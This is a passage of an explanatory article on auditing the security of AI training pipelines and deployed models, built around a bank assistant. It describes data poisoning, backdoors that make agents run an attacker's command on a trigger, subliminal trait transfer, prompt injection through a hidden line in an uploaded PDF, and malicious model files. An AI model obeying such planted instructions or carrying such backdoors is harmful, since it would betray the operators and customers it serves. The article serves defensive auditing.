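# Security audits of AI pipelines and deployed models, periodic and continuous

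## What an AI security audit is and why its findings expire

A security audit of an AI system is a documented check, against stated criteria, of whether the system and the process that produces it resist attack and tampering. The practice comes from ordinary computer security. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *security audit* as an independent review of a system's records and activities that judges whether its controls are adequate, looks for breaches and recommends changes.

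An auditor can read the code of conventional software to see what it will do, but a language model's behaviour isn't written out in this way. It comes from the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts a large body of text well. Anyone who can alter that text or the weights can therefore alter the behaviour. Developers also change these systems often, and a change can make last month's finding wrong even if nobody made a mistake.

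### A bank's assistant, from training data to daily use

Suppose a bank wants a website assistant that answers questions about cards, loans and fees. The bank takes a language model from a supplier, trains it further on its own material and connects it to a search over the bank's documents. The deployed model's pipeline is the chain of data collection, training, testing, packaging and release that produces it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, points out that several organisations often share this chain in generative AI. A weakness in the supplier's model can reach every application built on it.

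An attacker can tamper with a model's training data before the bank has done anything. Suppliers gather training text from the web, and some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace the pages. This is data poisoning, which means placing crafted examples in training data so that the model learns behaviour the attacker wants. The bank's own data is also vulnerable, since any customer may have written part of the old chat logs that the bank collects for training. Poisoned data can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In one case that Vassilev and colleagues describe, the trigger phrase works as a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak is an input that gets round the restrictions on a model's output.

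The bank then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset to adapt it to a task. Here the dataset is perhaps a few thousand good answers written by staff. Retraining means training a model again, wholly or in part, on new or changed data, as the bank might do when its products change. Attackers can target the weights at this stage. A malicious supplier can offer a model that already contains a backdoor, and Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which such backdoors survived both the customer's fine-tuning and additional safety training. The model may therefore be compromised even if the bank's own data is clean. Someone with access to the weights can also use fine-tuning to remove the model's refusals.

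Testing comes next, but it is hard for tests to catch a backdoor. The trigger has to be rare in normal use or people would notice it, so a test set of ordinary customer questions will probably never contain it. An insider can also get a bad model approved by editing the test questions or results. Developers have gamed tests in other industries, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives Volkswagen's diesel scandal as an example.

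The model is released as a set of files, and an attacker may replace one while it is being copied from one computer to another. The bank can detect this with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. By NIST's definition, finding two different files with the same hash must be computationally infeasible. The bank records the hash of the model it tested and compares it with the hash of the model it installs. A match shows only that the files are identical, so a model that already had a backdoor when the bank tested it will still pass.

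The assistant works from a system prompt, which contains the bank's standing instructions. For each question, a search component fetches relevant documents and places them beside the customer's words, in a setup called retrieval-augmented generation. The model receives the instructions, documents and question as one run of text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many attacks to this lack of separation, and compare it with the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old way of attacking databases. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits the lack of separation by hiding instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user or operator. A customer might upload a complaint as a PDF with a line in white type that tells the assistant to reveal its system prompt. If the bank has also let the assistant block cards or start refunds, the same trick can make it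 do so.

### Who checks what

People use the words audit, evaluation and test loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI developers, distinguishes them. An evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines activities, records, technologies and claims, using evidence, to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. NIST's *audit* entry adds that the process is independent and documented. NIST's *penetration testing* entry describes a test in which evaluators mimic real attacks to find ways round security features, mostly by looking for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single one. Continuous monitoring is automated measurement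 of a running system, with alerts when the system goes outside set limits.

At the bank, an evaluation might produce an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that make the system do what its rules forbid. A penetration test might find an attack route, such as one from the complaint PDF to the customer database. Monitoring produces counts and alerts continuously. The auditor can use all of this as evidence, along with training records, access logs and interviews, and must then decide whether the bank meets the criteria.

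The developers, at both the supplier and the bank, run most evaluations while they build. An internal audit team works for the bank but should be independent of the developers. NIST also counts an audit as internal when the bank hires an outside firm to do it on its behalf. External audits come from a second party, such as a business customer with a stake in the result, or from an independent third party. Vadlamani and colleagues describe internal teams as having white-box access, which covers the model's internals and training pipeline. Trusted third-party auditors typically get partial, or grey-box, access. Outside researchers and users have black-box access, which lets them send inputs and look at outputs.

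Auditors with more access tend to be less independent. Insiders know the most, but Brundage and colleagues warn of pressure on them to narrow a review or sign it off early so that a launch can go ahead. Outsiders who are free of that pressure often cannot see enough to judge. The bank's audit team can inspect all of the fine-tuning data and the document index, but will probably see none of the supplier's training data. Brundage and colleagues consider an audit of a company in this position fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. They propose four levels of assurance for audits of the model's developer. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer only at the highest level, and they consider the upper two levels not yet feasible.

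### A dated claim about one configuration

Suppose an auditor sends the bank's assistant 1,000 crafted messages on 3 March, and 12 of them get it to break a rule. The attack success rate is 1.2%, but only for those messages and for the weights, system prompt, documents and tools the assistant had at the time. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) calls an audit result "a dated claim" and defines its temporal validity as the period during which it accurately describes what the auditor tested.

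Facchini studied fairness, in particular how language models treat startup founders who differ in gender, origin and university, but security audits face the same difficulty. A year after the audit of four models in September 2025, providers had retired two and withdrawn a third from the access route the audit used. The fourth was still available under its old name but showed a significantly different pattern of bias. Brundage and colleagues think a conclusion can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". This is an expert judgment, not a measurement, and the true time must depend on what changes. Five kinds of change matter.

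1. New training data. An auditor who cleared the bank's dataset in March has not seen the chat logs that arrived in April. The course chapter *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* describes a common routine of full retraining every month or year with smaller updates in between, and tools that start a retraining run automatically when monitoring detects a problem. In that set-up new data can enter the model before anyone has looked at it.

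2. New weights. Any further training changes the numbers that produce the behaviour, even if the data is harmless. The same chapter explains catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites what a network had learned for an old one. A refusal that the auditor saw in March may be among the things lost. The supplier can also replace the model from its side.

3. Changed surroundings. The bank may edit the system prompt, connect a payment tool or add a folder of documents. Retrieval-augmented generation exists partly so that a system's knowledge can change without retraining, which means that the hash of the model file can match the audited one exactly while the assistant behaves differently.

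4. New uses. An assistant that the bank tested on questions about card fees may end up advising small firms on loans, or customers may start to paste in whole contracts. Vadlamani and colleagues list new and unintended uses among the things that tests before release cannot fully anticipate. A failure rate that was tolerable for opening hours may be intolerable for payments.

5. New attacks. Here nothing at the bank has changed. Someone publishes a technique that was not among the 1,000 messages, and it works. The March figure is still a correct record of March, but nobody can infer from it any longer that the assistant is safe to run.

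Some of these changes happen on a known day, such as the installation of a new model, while others happen gradually. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour compared with a reference period, for instance a slow rise in the share of customers who write in a language that the auditor never tested. According to dig.watch's *NSA and allies set AI data security standards*, *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, treats drift as one of three core data risks, along with tampered and poisoned datasets, because shifting data can reduce performance or create new vulnerabilities.

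Brundage and colleagues propose that every finding state its assumptions and the conditions under which it holds, and that it lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. For the March test, the conditions might be the hash of the weights, the version of the system prompt, the list of connected tools and the state of the document index. Checking these would detect the first three kinds of change fairly well. It would do little to detect new uses unless the bank also recorded the assistant's intended uses, and it cannot detect a new attack, which changes none of the listed conditions.

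### Periodic, triggered and continuous checks

A periodic audit repeats at fixed intervals, such as once a year. The fixed schedule makes it easy to plan and budget for, and auditors have time to examine the system in depth, but the system can change between audits. If the bank installs a new model a week after the annual audit, customers use an unaudited system for the next 51 weeks.

A triggered audit, full or partial, follows a specific event, such as a retraining run, a new data source or an incident. The bank needs a rule for which changes are material, meaning large enough to require such an audit. For smaller updates, a regression test may be enough. This is a fixed set of tests run on the old and new versions to find what the update made worse. Triggers fail when nobody notices the event, and it is easy to miss a supplier's unannounced update or an attack technique circulating among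 criminals.

Continuous monitoring covers the time between audits, but less thoroughly than an audit would. A program can count refused requests or compare file hashes every minute, but it cannot interview an engineer, and it finds only the kinds of problems that someone thought to measure.

Brundage and colleagues want to combine periodic deep assessments of slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture, event-triggered reviews for new releases and serious incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes quickly, such as the service's configuration. The timing of each check should match how fast the thing being checked changes, though the law sets part of the schedule for some systems.

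### Where continuous auditing came from

Accountants faced the snapshot problem long before AI developers did. In the 1980s large companies moved their records from paper to databases that changed all day, so an auditor who later examined a sample of documents was working from out-of-date records. Groomer and Murthy introduced the idea of continuous auditing in 1989. In October of that year, the Bell Laboratories paper *Continuous Process Audit System* contrasted the method with traditional audits of large database systems. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 1991; reprinted 2018) described the system built at Bell Laboratories for AT&T's internal auditors, which drew key measurements from large paperless systems onto a workstation where the auditors could follow them.

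In 1999 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants defined continuous auditing as a method for independent auditors to give written assurance in reports issued at the same time as the events they cover, or shortly after. By 2006 half of the firms that answered a PricewaterhouseCoopers survey used some form of it, according to *Putting Continuous Auditing Theory into Practice* (2018), although "some form" may include a wide range of practices.

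*Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence* (Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki, 2022) extends continuous auditing to AI. It argues that a system that keeps learning may comply with a standard on the day of the audit and break it later, and can change faster than human auditors can work. It concedes that many AI systems use fairly static models with periodic updates, for which the case is weaker. The paper defines continuous auditing of AI as a near-real-time electronic system that supports auditors by automatically and continuously checking an AI system against relevant norms and standards. This goes further than monitoring, because a monitor only reports a change, such as a one-tenth fall in refusals overnight, while a continuous audit has to compare the fall with a criterion and report the deviation to an auditor.

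They then looked for tools that could do this. They derived six criteria from the accounting literature, including that the process be automated, repeated and close to real time, and gave each published AI auditing tool or framework one point per criterion met. The largest group, 18 tools or frameworks, scored two or less. Few were directly suitable, and the better ones had little in common. The survey dates from 2022 and concentrated on ethics and potential harm more than on security, so it is poor evidence about the tools a bank could buy today. Its explanation of the difficulty is less dated. Continuous auditing in accounting deals mainly with purchase orders and invoices, where software can match one record against another. Deciding whether an assistant's answer breaks a rule often requires interpretation, and someone first has to turn the rule into a measurable test.

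An automated auditing system that is itself opaque would also need auditing, as would any opaque system used to audit it. Minkkinen and colleagues recommend keeping the auditing system simple and transparent enough for people to verify, and leaving the harder judgments to human auditors. Because the method requires constant access to the audited system, they expect it to suit internal audit teams best, at least at first. The bank's own employees would then have the most up-to-date evidence, and outside auditors would still visit periodically.

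## Auditing the data

The bank's assistant depends on four sets of data: the text, mostly from the web, that the supplier used for pretraining (the first and longest stage of training); the staff answers used for fine-tuning; the customer ratings and corrections that the bank saves for the next retraining run; and the document index. An auditor has to establish where the data came from and who could have changed it. The auditor mostly checks records, because reading the data is a weak test.

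The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released the main public guidance, *AI Data Security*, on 22 May 2025 with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In its notice, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA asked defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance. The agencies list ten general practices, including tracking where data came from, hashing it, signing revisions, restricting access, deleting data securely and repeating the risk assessment. Auditors can find a more detailed list of things to verify in *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published in June.

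### Sources, writers and versions

The auditor starts with a list of all datasets and asks for the origin, licence and supply contract of each. The Cloud Security Alliance wants a record of the data's path from source to model, including every transformation and curation step. Licences and contracts matter to security because they determine which data the bank may keep, when it must delete the data and what it can demand from the provider after an incident.

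The bank has to rely on assurances about the supplier's pretraining text. The agencies advise customers to consider requiring suppliers to formally certify that their systems are free of known compromised data. This certification would not cover undiscovered compromised data, which weakens it considerably, and the agencies concede that filtering web-scale data is "a best-effort endeavor". The bank should therefore also ask how the supplier filters its data and what test results support the method.

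The auditor next establishes who can write to each source. Anyone can edit most of Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots twice a month at known times. A malicious edit made just before a snapshot may enter the published copy before a volunteer reverts it. *AI Data Security* cites an estimate that attackers could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia in this way. It suggests copying pages into the snapshot in random order or holding edits for review before a snapshot.

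Comment sections give outsiders access to many more pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the language and quality filters. Together, these figures suggest that planted comments could get through on about 0.13% of crawled pages. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the training collection whose filters the researchers used. Those filters score whole pages, so a bad comment can pass if it appears alongside a good article. The researchers posted nothing on real websites and tested only one public set of filters, so the figure could differ considerably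 between developers.

At the bank, the list of writers includes staff, customers who leave feedback, everyone who can upload to the document folders, and any contractors who write or grade fine-tuning answers. The agencies want each revision signed by the person who made it. If a contractor's account turns out to be compromised, the bank can use the signatures to find every record that came from it.

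Auditors can easily overlook services that enrich data automatically. The agencies recommend filling gaps in metadata with reference data from trusted third parties. If an outside service adds an industry description to each business customer's chat log, that service can write to the training set, and the auditor should list it as a source. The auditor should also list programs that rewrite or translate text. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed crude poison but preserved roughly two-thirds of planted claims. The auditor needs the filtering rules used for each training run too, because changing a threshold can alter a dataset as much as adding a source.

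Hashes and version records show whether data changed after someone approved it. The agencies recommend that the curator of a dataset publish a hash of each item and that users discard any download that doesn't match. This protects against an attacker who buys a domain listed in the dataset and replaces its pages, which the agencies say can cost as little as $60. They recommend that developers then store the data in a signed database that allows additions but no unrecorded edits. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the developer should abort the run and audit the database.

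A raw web crawl has no approved original to hash. The agencies suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different sites, and they advise organisations that cannot vet crawled data to avoid it for now.

Customer chats contain names, account numbers and occasionally passwords. The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors check that someone approved the use of customer data in training and that the bank anonymised it. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* points out that copies may also remain in input logs, feedback and backups. The model may have memorised some of the data too, so the auditor should test whether it will repeat any. The Alliance also wants records that identify every model that may contain a given person's data. These records are meant for deletion requests, but after a poisoning incident they would also help the bank work out which models the bad data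 had reached.

The document index needs all these checks even though the bank never trains on it. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents per target question. The model that ranks documents for the search component was also trained on data and can contain a backdoor. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), such a backdoor remained after further training on 27,500 clean examples.

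### The 250-document experiment

Until recently, researchers tended to assume that to poison a model, an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of its training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model that is a lot of text, which somewhat reassured developers. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested the assumption in the largest pretraining poisoning experiment up to that time.

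Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (individual weights). They used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that many tokens per parameter. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

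Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

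The team found the same pattern when they used fine-tuning to teach a model a more dangerous behaviour. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. The researchers note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but say this route is less well studied than poisoning web data.

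These results cast doubt on one recommendation in *AI Data Security*, which was published five months earlier. The agencies suggest that if there are only a few poisoned samples, adding clean data can "outnumber" them so that the model "forgets" them. In the experiments, the model learned from the poisoned samples even though there were very few. Training on clean data after the poisoning did slowly weaken another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. But the speed varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned samples, so an auditor can't treat a period of clean training as proof that a backdoor is gone.

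### What a random sample can find

If the documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest model's training set has 260 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. An auditor who reads a random share *f* of the training set has a 1 − *f* chance of leaving out any given poisoned document. The chance of leaving out all 250 is about (1 − *f*)²⁵⁰, so the chance that the sample contains at least one is about 1 − (1 − *f*)²⁵⁰.

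| Documents read | Share of the training set | Chance of including any poisoned document |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0004% | 0.1% |
| 26,000 | 0.01% | 2.5% |
| 260,000 | 0.1% | 22% |
| 2.6 million | 1% | 92% |

Under the older assumption that attackers poison a fixed share of the training set, say 0.1%, a random sample of 3,000 documents has a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned document, whatever the size of the set. If attackers instead poison a fixed 250 documents, the auditor has to sample about 1.2% of the set for the same chance. With the usual amount of training text for each model, that is about 143,000 documents for the smallest model in the experiment and 3.1 million for the largest. An auditor who always samples 0.1% would miss all the poisoned documents nearly four times out of five, even though the sample grows with the training set.

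Software can scan 3 million documents, but it also has to detect the poisoned ones. If it detects one poisoned document in ten, scanning a 1% sample is no better than checking 0.1% of the documents with perfect detection, and the chance of finding any poison drops from 92% to 22%. Staff can read all of the bank's few thousand fine-tuning answers, though they too must be able to recognise the poisoned ones.

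### From gibberish to harmful actions

Gibberish is only a nuisance, and it is a simple behaviour to teach a model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic safety training, or whether more complex behaviour needs more documents, so 250 documents is not a general threshold for harm.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, poisoning only the pretraining data. They then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run an attacker's command whenever the trigger appeared.

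The backdoor survived all the later training. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest agent issued the command on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was ordinary text that a user's request might contain, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string hidden in other material. These rates are high partly because the researchers ran each prompt 32 times and counted it if the agent issued the command even once. They argue that an attacker also gets many chances against a deployed agent. With the ordinary-text trigger, the smaller models issued the command on 51.9% and 13.1% of prompts, so the attack was more effective on larger models.

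That 0.1% amounted to roughly 500,000 documents. When the team used only 2,500 documents in the 4-billion-parameter model, with the rare-string trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, though they ran this version only once. A harmful action can evidently survive clean training, but planting it reliably took far more than 250 documents here. The poisoning also did not show up on general benchmarks, where the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

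Graf and colleagues got a more reassuring result with a milder attack. They planted opinions that favoured one company over a competitor, and clean instruction training removed most of the effect. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters retained less than 15% of it, compared with about 40% for a model with 65 million. The two studies' results may differ because a general preference affects ordinary answers, where clean training can correct it, while a backdoor has no effect without a trigger that is absent from the clean data. If so, later training is least useful against backdoors, which auditors should worry about most.

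### Why content filters miss things

A filter could probably catch documents that end in gibberish. Hu and colleagues compared two other kinds of poisoned document, one imitating conversations with an agent and one describing the desired behaviour in ordinary prose. The prose was harder to filter and worked much better, reaching 92.7% with the ordinary-text trigger, compared with 3.2% for the imitation conversations.

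Some harmful data has no suspicious content. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the rest. The copy chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original did. A model that earlier training had made broadly harmful passed on its bad behaviour in the same way, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with negative associations. Cloud and colleagues called the effect subliminal learning. A filter that looks for harmful meaning can't detect such data, because statistical patterns among the numbers carry the trait.

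Gisler and colleagues obtained a similar effect with ordinary sentences. They instructed a model to love dolphins and had it paraphrase unrelated statements. A copy trained on the paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than one trained on neutral paraphrases. The increase was still 18.1 points when the sentences insulted dolphins. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals they tried.

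In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trace the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained the whole model, and it mostly vanished when the system prompt in testing differed from the one in training. One model named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the matching prompt and 12.9% with no prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. The researchers could not examine OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect, because OpenAI does not publish its procedure. A bank that adapts a supplier's model is quite likely to use LoRA or a service like OpenAI's, so these limits give it little protection.

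*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to an attack that works between different models. The filters the researchers tested caught less than 6% of the poisoned records, even when a filtering model had a full description of the attack. The attack's success depended on the share of poisoned records rather than their number, so the rule from the 250-document experiment does not cover every kind of poisoning.

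The agencies' advice to remove statistical outliers before training is still worth following because it stops cruder attacks. But *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), another survey, reports that most defences applied during training are largely ineffective against poisoned samples that look statistically normal. Researchers are also trying to detect the hidden patterns directly. One method listed in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) examines a model's average internal response to a whole dataset. For now, an auditor learns more from a record of which model generated the data. Gisler and colleagues suggest keeping such records and testing the generating model for unwanted traits.

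### What to re-check when the data changes

*AI Data Security* calls for verification and validation each time new data or user feedback enters a model, and for cleaning the data again before any training that adjusts the weights. If the bank keeps a good version history, it can list exactly which records it added, changed or removed since the last audit, so the auditor doesn't have to start over each time.

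Such a list makes sampling useful again. Suppose the bank adds 100,000 chat logs in April and an attacker has hidden 250 poisoned ones among them. By the formula above, an auditor who reads about 1,200 of the new logs has a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned log. Two people could read that many in a few days. If the bank cannot separate the new records from the old, the auditor has to sample the whole collection and loses this advantage. Records that outsiders could write, or that another model generated, deserve heavier sampling.

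The source's access history can reveal tampering that the records do not. The auditor looks for new accounts, new contractors, bursts of edits shortly before a collection date, and web domains that have changed owners. Graf and colleagues propose comparing snapshots of the same page over time and treating pages with new user comments as higher risk. An enrichment service also needs a new review if its owner or data sources have changed.

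The auditor then tests the old and new models for behaviours the new data could teach. If the April logs contain refund disputes, the tests should include attempts to get an improper refund. They should use the deployed system prompt, because a trait may appear only with that prompt. Since a trigger can be ordinary text, the auditor should also insert names and phrases from the new records into otherwise harmless requests and compare the two models' answers. The auditor should repeat each request many times, because a weak backdoor may produce the bad behaviour only once in dozens of attempts. The same tests may reveal weaker refusals, which even harmless new data can cause.

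An audit can easily include direct questions about a model's preferences. When Draganov and colleagues tried this, a judging model flagged every evaluation of the models with a planted preference, but also 30% of the evaluations of a clean model. The judging model did substantially worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

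## Auditing the training process and the model files

Checking the data is of little use if the model that answers customers isn't the one the bank trained on it. The auditor therefore uses lineage records to trace the running assistant back to one training run, one set of test results and one approval. For each file, these records list the data, code and settings that produced it and the person or program that ran the step. If the bank fine-tuned a new model on the April chat logs and installed it in May, for example, the auditor would use the records to check that the running model came from that fine-tuning run.

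### From the training code to the running assistant

The auditor needs a complete list of the bank's models before tracing one of them. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends taking the list from the model registry, where developers store finished versions, and comparing it with the logs of training jobs and deployments. If a model in service has no logged training job, someone has probably substituted it or bypassed the normal process.

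For the April model, the auditor asks for the training code, the settings and the job log, and checks that the code that ran is the version a second engineer reviewed. This check can expose an insider who changed the code to add poisoned examples during the run. Those examples would not be in the stored dataset, so inspecting it would not reveal them.

The training code also relies on outside software packages, often hundreds of them. The bank should keep a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package, and a log of what each machine installed. A difference between the two may mean a machine fetched a tampered package.

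On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. LiteLLM is a popular Python library that lets an application call models from many suppliers. The malicious code searched each computer for passwords, cloud credentials and other keys and sent them to the attackers. In one version, it ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. PyPI blocked the package within hours. LiteLLM's maintainers believed that the attackers had got in through a compromised version of Trivy, a security scanner used in their build process. Anyone who had pinned an earlier version in a lock file was safe. Those who installed the latest version that day had to replace every credential on the machine. An auditor who finds a bad version in an install log should also check what the stolen keys could be used to change, since one of them may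 give access to the model registry.

The evidence for the machines that train and package the model includes the list of people and programs that can log in, the access logs, and the dates the bank last replaced its keys. A login with the account of a contractor who left in March could mean that an attacker is using stolen credentials.

Training code saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends signing a model as early as possible because an insider could tamper with it between the end of training and its release. If the bank hashes each checkpoint as the code saves it, the auditor can detect if someone later replaces it.

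Each model version in the registry should have a test report that gives the hash of the tested file, and an approval from someone who did not train the model. Comparing that hash with the released file's hash would reveal a bad model that someone had released with a good model's test results.

The auditor then hashes the files on the server that handles customer requests and compares the hashes with those of the approved files to detect any replaced file. However, the program that runs the model can be tampered with even if the model file is unchanged. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that current checks focus on the model file and neglect the environment that executes it. The auditor should therefore compare the packages installed on this server with the lock file too.

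### How model signing works

A stored hash is no protection if the attacker can replace it along with the file. Model signing deals with this in three steps.

1. Hashing. The signing program hashes every file in the release and puts the hashes in a list, called a manifest.

2. Signing. The program uses a private key, which only the signer should hold, to compute a signature for the manifest. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed this exact list.

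3. Verification. The server checks the signature, hashes the files on its own disk and compares each result with the manifest. If an attacker has changed a file, its hash no longer matches. If the attacker has also edited the manifest, the signature fails.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing models. One signature can cover the weights, configuration files, datasets and tokenizer. NVIDIA signs each model version in its catalogue this way.

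An attacker who steals a private key can sign anything. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, reduces this risk with certificates that last just long enough to sign one model. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, each certificate is tied to the identity of the developer or the training job, and a log records every signing. The bank can watch the log for models that a rogue employee has signed in its name, and the auditor can compare the log with the list of training jobs.

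The Coalition for Secure AI wants the server to verify the model just before loading it into memory, because a file can change after an earlier check. The server must also confirm who signed the model, since an attacker can produce a valid signature with another key. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that producers have begun to sign models but that enforcing verification on the serving side remains manual, so the check may not happen. The auditor can test whether the server enforces it by changing one byte in a copy of the model and trying to start a test server with that copy. If the server starts, the signature is not protecting the model from tampering.

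A signature may also be incomplete, because developers commonly sign the weights but not the templates and settings that determine how the model receives its input. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that exploits these unsigned files. The attack fails if the developer signs the whole release and the server verifies all of it. The bank's signed release should include the system prompt.

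Compression creates another gap. To run a model on cheaper hardware, developers often quantise it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. The resulting file has a different hash, so the original's signature does not cover it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF collections on the model-sharing site Hugging Face (GGUF is a common format for compressed models). None of the 198 with usable files recorded the software environment that produced them, so an outsider could not repeat the compression from the published information and compare the results.

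The problem lies mostly in the records. Liu and Tsai took four better-documented collections and supplied two missing details: a compiler setting and, for some models, the exact compression recipe. They then reproduced seven of eight compressed files bit for bit on one common type of processor. If the bank compresses the April model itself, it can keep these details. It should also run its security tests on the compressed file, because Liu and Tsai check only whether a model was compressed faithfully, and a malicious model could pass that check.

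### Model files that can run code

Opening a model file can run an attacker's commands on the computer. Python's pickle format stores an object as instructions for rebuilding it. These instructions can call functions, and an attacker can choose one that runs a command while the file loads. PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, has long relied on pickle. The newer safetensors format contains only numbers and a description of their layout, so it can be loaded without such instructions.

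In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face with malicious pickle files. Loading either model opened a connection that let an attacker control the victim's computer. The attackers had compressed the files in an unusual way, and Hugging Face's scanner did not flag them. Hugging Face removed both models within a day of hearing from ReversingLabs. The company's researchers thought the models looked more like a test of the technique than an active campaign.

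The bank can forbid pickle files, a rule that the Coalition for Secure AI gives as an example of a deployment policy. The auditor then searches the registry and the servers for pickle files. A signature does not replace this rule, since anyone can sign a malicious pickle file.

### Bills of materials and newly found flaws

When a flaw in a package becomes public, the bank has to find out quickly which of its models and servers use that package. It can look this up in a bill of materials. The developer ralphbean, writing on the issue tracker of the OMS signing project, describes the AI version as an inventory of a model's components, training datasets, foundation models and dependencies. For the April model, it would list the supplier's model and version, the staff answers, the chat logs, and every package with its version number.

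SPDX and CycloneDX are the two main formats. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that they don't record which working session introduced a change, which AI model and tools produced it, or whether a person reviewed it. Sharif, in a draft specification for the Internet Engineering Task Force, adds that they document a model's lineage without cryptographic verification. The bank could sign the list to prevent later edits, but the list may still be incomplete, so the auditor should compare it with the packages on the machines.

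A sound audit finding can become wrong even if the pipeline stays the same. PyTorch has an option that restricts what a pickle file can do, and developers had treated it as the safe way to load files from strangers. In April 2025, PyTorch's maintainers disclosed that in all versions up to 2.5.1, a crafted file could run code even with the option switched on. An auditor who had approved the bank's use of this loading procedure in March would have had to withdraw the approval in April.

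The CVE catalogue, the main public list of software flaws, gained about 40,000 entries in 2024, or more than 100 a day. Only a few in any year will affect the bank's assistant, but checking the bill of materials against the catalogue once a year would leave the bank exposed to those few for months. A program can run this check every day, and staff can start with the flaws that attackers already use.

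Lock files protected users from the malicious LiteLLM versions, but they also keep old flaws in place until someone upgrades. The bank has to review each upgrade as a change to the pipeline and repeat the tests that depend on the package.

### What the training settings reward

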